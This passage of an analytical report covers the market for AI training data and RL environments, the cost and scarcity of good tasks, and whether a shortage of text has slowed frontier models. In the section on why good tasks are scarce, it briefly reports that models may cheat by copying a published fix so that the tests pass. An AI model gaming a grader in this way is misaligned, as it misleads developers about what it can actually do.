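The supply of this work has grown very quickly. Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, earned between $5 million and $10 million a year from AI training soon after it entered the business. About a year later, the figure was nearly $1 billion, according to The Information. The table adds revenue figures for Surge (Moreau, *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, 2026), Snorkel AI (中财网, *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元*, 2026) and Turing (Turing, *Newsroom*).

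| Supplier | Revenue per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion | June 2026 |
| Surge | $1.4 billion | 2025 |
| Handshake (AI training only) | nearly $1 billion | 2026 |
| Snorkel AI | over $350 million | September 2026 |
| Turing | $300 million | January 2025 |

These figures add up to about $5 billion a year, including what the companies pass on to contractors. The total is rough because the figures are from different dates and leave out other suppliers, such as Scale AI. By comparison, OpenAI alone planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder.

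### How a model learns from a coding task

Suppliers increasingly sell reinforcement learning environments, in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and start-ups about these environments for Epoch AI in early 2026. One common kind is a copy of a software project as it was just before a programmer fixed a bug.

Suppose an online shop's software charges the wrong total when a customer enters two discount codes. The environment contains the buggy software and tools for reading, editing and running its code. The model's prompt is a request to fix the total.

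The model starts from this state many times, perhaps 64. It chooses its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. In one it may rewrite the discount rule, and in another it may change the wrong file.

After each attempt, the grader runs two sets of tests. One set failed because of the bug and should now pass. The other set already passed and should still pass, so it catches repairs that break something else. An attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

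The training program then updates the model. GRPO, a widely used method, starts by subtracting the group's average score from each attempt's score. If 8 of the 64 attempts succeed, the average is 0.125, so each success gets 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable, so nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy.

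Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing for each result. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that an attempt takes 500,000 tokens, so 64 attempts take 32 million tokens and yield only 64 scores. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480. A lab that used the task in five training runs would spend $2,400 on compute.

### Why good tasks are scarce

A model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score, because training relies on how each score differs from the average. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. At 2%, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success. If the model succeeds only one time in a thousand, the chance falls to 6%, and nearly all the compute produces nothing. A task that nobody has solved may also be impossible.

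Labs may discard a training task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Unlike web pages, which can help train every new generation of models, tasks become less useful as models improve, so their makers have to keep supplying harder ones.

The interviewees worry most about cheating. A model might find the published repair online or in later versions of the project's code instead of fixing the discount bug itself. The tests would pass, and training would make cheating more likely. Makers of environments have to test and revise them many times to close such loopholes. Even when a model doesn't cheat, tests can't always distinguish a well-designed repair from a clumsy one.

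Labs also need a variety of training tasks. Maths problems are easy to write and score, but one founder found that they did little for a model's other abilities. Demand is growing for tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, which require realistic copies of business software. In 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

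Prices depend on the quality of the copy and the difficulty of the task:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000 |
| Unusually complex software task | $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |

Training tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. Turing, a company that sells training data, advertises more than a million tasks. A million new ones would cost between $200 million and $2 billion at the usual prices, which a frontier lab could afford.

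Mechanize argues that cheap tasks are a false economy because a bad task wastes the $2,400 of compute that a lab spends on it. Mechanize makes environments, so it has an interest in high prices for them. The $2,400 figure also assumes a price of $15 per million tokens, which is probably well above what a lab pays to run its own model. The argument is weaker at lower compute prices but still holds.

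The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year, and projects that labs' spending will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even with that growth, Anthropic would spend well under $1 billion. But Wing VC counted only suppliers that focus on coding and computer use, and Anthropic also builds environments itself.

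Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts are fairly easy to find, but that it is harder to manage them and check their work, including whether they secretly had a chatbot do it. Task writers need to know their field and have a sense of what current models get wrong, but they don't need to be AI researchers. Building environments therefore draws less on the supply of top researchers than one might expect, although it can occupy many engineers, as it did at Meta.

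Outside suppliers can also leak a lab's plans, since a list of tasks reveals which abilities the lab is trying to improve. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach in 2026. Confidentiality is one reason labs now build more environments themselves.

### Can AI build the environments?

AI can do much of the programming. In early 2026, a researcher at one lab complained to Barber and Denain that most AI-written copies of websites were too buggy to be useful. Coding models have improved a lot since then, so making a working copy is probably no longer the main difficulty.

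Coding tasks are the easiest to produce automatically. A program can search a project's history for bug fixes that came with tests. A model can also break working code and use the existing tests to check whether another model has repaired it. Breaking code is easier than fixing it, so a model can set tasks that it cannot yet reliably solve.

In law or medicine, someone first has to decide what counts as a good answer. At Snorkel AI, experts design the scenarios and scoring rules, and thousands of specialized AI models do much of the quality checking, according to 中财网. If models wrote the scoring rules too, they would again be judging their own work. So AI can already make environments cheaper and more plentiful, but in these fields people still have to define success.

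### Private messages and posts

Most of what people write never appears in search results. Villalobos and colleagues used a few large platforms to estimate how much text closed platforms hold in total. Facebook, for example, has 3 billion users who each write about one post and five comments a month. They then divided each platform's text by its share of web traffic to estimate the total. Reddit is public, but they included it as a check.

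| Platform | Tokens | Share of web traffic | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 trillion | 3.6% | 3,000 trillion |
| Instagram | 8 trillion | 1.5% | 580 trillion |
| Twitter | 17 trillion | 1.3% | 1,370 trillion |
| Reddit | 0.6 trillion | 0.44% | 140 trillion |

The implied totals differ by a factor of about 20. Their geometric mean is 760 trillion tokens, which Villalobos and colleagues expected to be right only to within a factor of ten.

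Messaging apps hold a similar amount of text. Meta's apps handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and a sample of WhatsApp messages averaged 5.66 words. Villalobos and colleagues converted this to 4.5 tokens per message, or 165 trillion tokens a year. But at 0.8 words per token, the average message should be about 7 tokens, and the yearly total roughly 260 trillion. At either rate, several years of messages come to more than 1,000 trillion tokens.

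Adding text from closed platforms and messages to a high estimate of the indexed web gives about 3,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues thought the added text would delay running out by about a year and a half. The delay is short because training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, or about six-fold in two years.

The total leaves out email. Villalobos and colleagues guessed that a tenth of emails are unique and that these average 50 words, which would come to 625 trillion tokens a year. A decade of email at that rate could triple the total but would add only another 15 months.

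No lab could use all of this text. People wrote it for friends, family and coworkers, and Villalobos and colleagues say that training on it without the writers' consent would gravely violate their privacy and probably bring legal challenges. Models can memorize their training data, as the German case over song lyrics showed, so a model trained on private messages might reveal someone's address or illness to a stranger. WhatsApp also encrypts messages so that even Meta can't read them.

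Rival companies own different parts of the stock. Meta has about 108 trillion tokens from Facebook and Instagram. If a fifth of that is worth training on, as on the web, Meta would gain about 22 trillion tokens. This would postpone a shortage by less than three months if added to 100 trillion good tokens from the web. X, formerly Twitter, belongs to the same group as xAI, and its text would add about two weeks by the same calculation. These figures are probably too high, because social media posts tend to be poorer training data than web pages.

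### Conversations with chatbots

Labs also collect text from their own users. OpenAI's models reportedly generated about 100 billion words a day in 2024, a figure cited by Villalobos and colleagues. If users wrote one word for every ten the models generated, which is a guess, they produced 3.7 trillion words in a year, or about 4.6 trillion tokens. That is nearly a third as much text as Llama 3 was trained on, though much of it would be repetitive.

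Users' actions after reading an answer may be more useful for training than the text they write. A programmer who undoes a suggested change or rephrases a request shows that the model's answer failed. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn data from its users into training tasks, according to Barber and Denain. These tasks come from work people wanted done, so they may be more realistic than tasks contractors invent.

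These signals are noisy. People may abandon a good answer because they were interrupted, or accept a bad one because they missed the mistake. Conversations can also contain medical details or a company's trade secrets. A lab that removes all of these may lose some of the most informative examples.

The companies with the most users have an advantage here that money alone can't easily buy. But businesses may keep some of their knowledge to themselves. Foody expects more of them to train an open model on their own way of working, without sharing that knowledge with frontier labs. His company, Mercor, sells services for this, so he has reason to promote the idea.

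### Images and video

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its videos to 1,350 trillion. To get these figures, they counted each image as 30 tokens. One study had found that an image contains at least as much information as about three tokens of text, while programs that prepare images for models often use hundreds of tokens for each, and 30 is roughly the geometric mean. At 30 tokens each, a trillion photographs a year for ten years comes to 300 trillion tokens. But this counts every photograph people take, and most stay on phones or in private accounts.

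The video estimate starts from the 500 hours that people upload to YouTube every minute, or nearly a trillion seconds a year. It counts each second as a separate image, multiplies by ten years, and divides by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic. At 30 tokens per second, the total is about 4,000 trillion tokens. The published figure of 1,350 trillion corresponds to 10 tokens per second, so the estimate could be three times as high on its own assumptions.

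If all these tokens were as useful as text, adding them to the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web would postpone a shortage by 20 months, or about two and a half years with the higher figure for video. Video is much easier to produce than writing. If every camera sensor made in 2020 recorded for a year, the footage would be about a thousand times longer than all the video now online, though most of it would show very little happening.

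There is little evidence that images and video improve a model's language ability. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aghajanyan and colleagues, who found that several kinds of data had some synergy with text when a model trained on equal amounts of both. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much missing text a given amount of video could replace. Many models accept images, but this doesn't show that images improve their language ability, since developers have good reason to train on images anyway.

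Speech is the part of video most likely to help, because a transcript is ordinary text. People speak at up to about 160 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second. At that rate, ten years of YouTube uploads would contain at most a little over 30 trillion tokens of speech, about twice Llama 3's training data. The usable amount must be much smaller, since many videos consist of music, silence, or someone repeating what others have said. Google owns YouTube, so it has easier access to these recordings than its rivals do.

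## Whether a shortage of text has slowed frontier models

The forecasts of when text will run out date from 2024, and labs have since trained several generations of models. If a shortage of text were already limiting progress, the datasets labs report would have stopped growing, and models would be improving more slowly. Developers would be repeating or rewriting the text they have and shifting their spending to other kinds of data. Some of these changes could happen even with plenty of text, so each needs to be checked against other explanations.

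### Reported dataset sizes

The table lists token counts that developers gave in technical reports and announcements. The last column shows how large the biggest dataset would be if it had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | Date | Training tokens | 2.4-fold trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 18 trillion | 22 trillion |
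| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | about 40 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 45 trillion |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 36 trillion | 52 trillion |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 75 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | over 32 trillion | 86 trillion |

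OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI publish no such figures for their main models. Mistral gave none for Mistral Large 2, and Amazon gave none for Nova Pro. The table therefore provides little information about the labs with the most compute.

The largest datasets kept up with the trend until April 2025, but none of the later models in the table used more than Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens. By December 2026 the trend had reached about 150 trillion. The largest dataset grew from 15 to 40 trillion tokens over the whole period, or roughly 1.45-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach 100 trillion around the middle of 2029.

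A shortage of text could explain this levelling off, but so could a lack of compute, since the developers in the table had much less of it than the leaders. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion active parameters for each token, so its pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total. It was still trained on more than 480 tokens per active parameter, so with more compute, Moonshot would probably have wanted a larger model before more text.

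Token counts also depend on how far a developer chooses to overtrain. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout, which uses only 17 billion parameters per token, on more than twice as many tokens as the largest Llama 3.1 model, with about a ninth of the compute.

The amount of unique text could also have stopped growing earlier than the table suggests. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines a dataset's size as the number of distinct data points, however often the model sees each one. But developers usually report how many tokens the model processed, which includes repeats, and Meta's training mixture for Llama 4 contained images and video as well as text.

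The evidence for Anthropic is indirect. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that people overestimate the compute behind its models. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens. At 220 tokens per parameter, the ratio suggested for a model that uses very few of its expert components at a time, it needs about 61 trillion.

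Both figures are below the 100 trillion good unique tokens that the web may contain. If compute had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest runs would now take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 50 times McCandlish's limit. The forecast of a shortage in 2028 assumed similar growth. McCandlish was describing released models, though, and Anthropic may have trained larger ones.

### Rewritten text and paid data

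Developers do rewrite and repeat text, as they would if text were scarce. In its Kimi K2 report, Moonshot gives the limited supply of high-quality human data as a reason to get more out of each token. Alibaba's Qwen team doubled its dataset between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, partly by adding text from beyond ordinary web pages. It used one model to extract text from PDF-like documents and others to write textbooks, questions and code. It also expanded from 29 languages to 119.

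DatologyAI found that rewritten text can be better for training than fresh text, so the popularity of rewriting is weak evidence of a shortage. Repeating an entire dataset many times would be better evidence, since a lab with unused text of equal quality has little reason to do it. The published recipes mostly repeat selected documents, which suggests a shortage of the best text, or of text on particular subjects, more than a shortage of usable text in general.

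Spending has also moved in the predicted direction, and suppliers of expert work and training tasks now take in around $5 billion a year. But labs buy these tasks mainly for reinforcement learning, which would be worth paying for even if the web were ten times as large.

### Capabilities have risen faster

The prediction about capabilities has failed. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, so at that rate the best score would have reached about 168 by November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, beating the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the new record as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

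A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. Growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, also sped up in October 2024, by 40%. The exact turning point is uncertain, but both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

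This is the main reason the rise in capabilities doesn't show that text is plentiful. Among models without this kind of reasoning, the best score rose by only 6 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and GPT-4.5, the last model in that series, scored 137.6 almost two years later.

Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 allow a more direct comparison. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so later training can't improve it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists it for four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's own version of the capability index:

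| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of the others but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. So for about a year, capabilities could have kept rising quickly even if pretraining had stopped improving.

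Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, and a better pretrained model may gain more from it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge and post-training as the stage that lets the model use it. If that is right, a shortage of text could slow progress later, once labs have gotten most of what they can from the models they already have.

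### Pretraining loss fell sharply in 2026

A shortage of text should flatten the loss curve, because each increase in model size lowers the loss by less when the amount of text stays fixed.

The loss of OpenAI's models was fairly flat for a while and then fell much faster, according to measurements its chief scientist published in November (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 to choosing between 2.1.

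*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.76 would have taken more than five years at the old rate but takes nine months at the new one.

A shortage of text does not seem to have caused the slow period. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4, and its loss was barely lower, but it was much cheaper to run. OpenAI had apparently used better methods to cut costs instead of lowering the loss. GPT-4.5, a much larger and more expensive model, did lower the loss.

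However, the test text came from OpenAI's own codebase. A lab could do better on it by training on more code, and the supply of code is growing fast now that AI writes so much of it. The results could look different on history books or news reports. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mixture as a source of future gains. He also wants to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would help show whether OpenAI just ran larger training runs or learned more from each one.

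*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a chart showing that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable, and Anthropic warns that changes to training or to the test format can shift the numbers.

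Anthropic's newest unreleased model, from November 2026, has a much lower loss than its predecessors, according to 机器之心. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that it also scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. (Anthropic's scores run several points higher than Epoch AI's, so the two scales aren't interchangeable.) A reader replying to Lifland inferred from the loss chart that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came from the same pretraining run. If so, Anthropic produced a new model generation without any new pretraining text.

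The 2026 data suggest that text is not the binding constraint on pretraining today, at least for code. Something other than human writing from the web must have improved, whether compute, methods, or the supply of code. Better methods are a plausible explanation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. If the methods that save compute also help models learn more from each token, a given stock of text would last longer.

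### What lab leaders have said about data

Lab leaders have predicted trouble with data for years but have disagreed about how serious it would be. In 2023 Dario Amodei put the chance that a lack of data would interrupt scaling at about 10%. The year before, Villalobos and colleagues had put the chance of a significant slowdown by 2040 at 20%.

Ilya Sutskever was far more definite in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, where he said that the field had reached "peak data", because there is only one internet, and that pretraining as people knew it would end. Elon Musk went further in January 2025 and said that AI training had already used up all human data. OpenMined rejects both statements because they ignore private data. Both are also too strong as descriptions of public text, since no developer had reported using close to 100 trillion tokens.

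People who run pretraining have usually described the limit as more gradual. In April 2025 Dan Selsam, who worked on GPT-4.5, said in a conversation published by OpenAI that compute was growing faster than data and that data would become the bottleneck. Selsam expected that overcoming it would require algorithms that learn more from the same text.

A lab with a limited dataset can still improve its models quickly if its researchers keep finding better ways to use it, so two statements from Google DeepMind in late 2025 can both be true. When Gemini 3 came out that November, Oriol Vinyals, one of the heads of the Gemini project, said that the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen and that there were no walls in sight, though he was also promoting a new product. A month later Sebastian Borgeaud, a pretraining lead for Gemini 3 and one of the Chinchilla study's main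 authors, said the field was moving from effectively unlimited data to limited data.

Pachocki's outlook is the most optimistic. According to overfeed.news, he thinks another "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as soon as 2027. He has seen OpenAI's unpublished results, so his view deserves more weight than an outsider's, but it is still a forecast about research that OpenAI hasn't finished.

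Sutskever's prediction was partly right, since labs did turn from simply enlarging pretraining to reinforcement learning and better methods. But OpenAI's loss figures show that pretraining kept improving, and improved fastest more than a year after his talk.

### Checkable tasks and open-ended work

Capability indexes rely heavily on tests whose answers are easy to check, so they could fail to detect a slowdown on other tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave real tasks from Epoch AI's work to six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

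Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose results are easy to verify. In their own project, CRUX, AI agents attempted open-ended research and wrote papers that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected.

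That is good evidence of a gap, but not yet of a growing one. The result dates from July 2026, before the release of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and it comes from the project's first round. Showing growth would require repeating the test, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. Reviewers at the best conferences also reject most papers written by people, so a rejection alone doesn't put an agent below the average researcher. An unambiguous rejection, though, suggests that the papers weren't close to being accepted.

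Scarce text does not seem to explain the gap, because models are not weakest on the subjects with the least writing about them; if anything, they are weaker where there is more. Mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, yet Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematical results. Far more text exists about business, politics and history, where much of the work is open-ended.

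Scarce feedback explains this better. A program can score a proof or a piece of code at almost no cost, so a model can practise on it as often as the lab's compute allows. If an expert needed three hours to judge a research paper and charged $85 an hour, judging 64 attempts at one paper would cost more than $16,000. On Mechanize's assumptions, the compute for 64 attempts at a coding task costs about $480. A rubric makes judging much cheaper, but it covers only the qualities its writer anticipated, and good research often has others.

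A lack of text showing how researchers decide what to do next may also have slowed frontier models. Researchers publish their finished papers but seldom their abandoned drafts, their failed experiments, or the arguments that made them change direction, so even all the papers in a field contain very little about these decisions. More ordinary web pages wouldn't help much. Labs can record such decisions when their own staff and customers work with AI, as Anthropic did with the research sessions it used to test Claude's judgment.

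Open-ended projects also tend to be longer than benchmark tasks, so an early mistake has more time to spoil the result. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 98% of the time finishes without an error in only 36% of attempts. Better training on long coding tasks might reduce such errors on all kinds of tasks, even with no new text about open-ended work. A study could separate the effect of length from that of missing feedback by comparing short and long tasks of both kinds and checking whether the performance gap remains at equal length.
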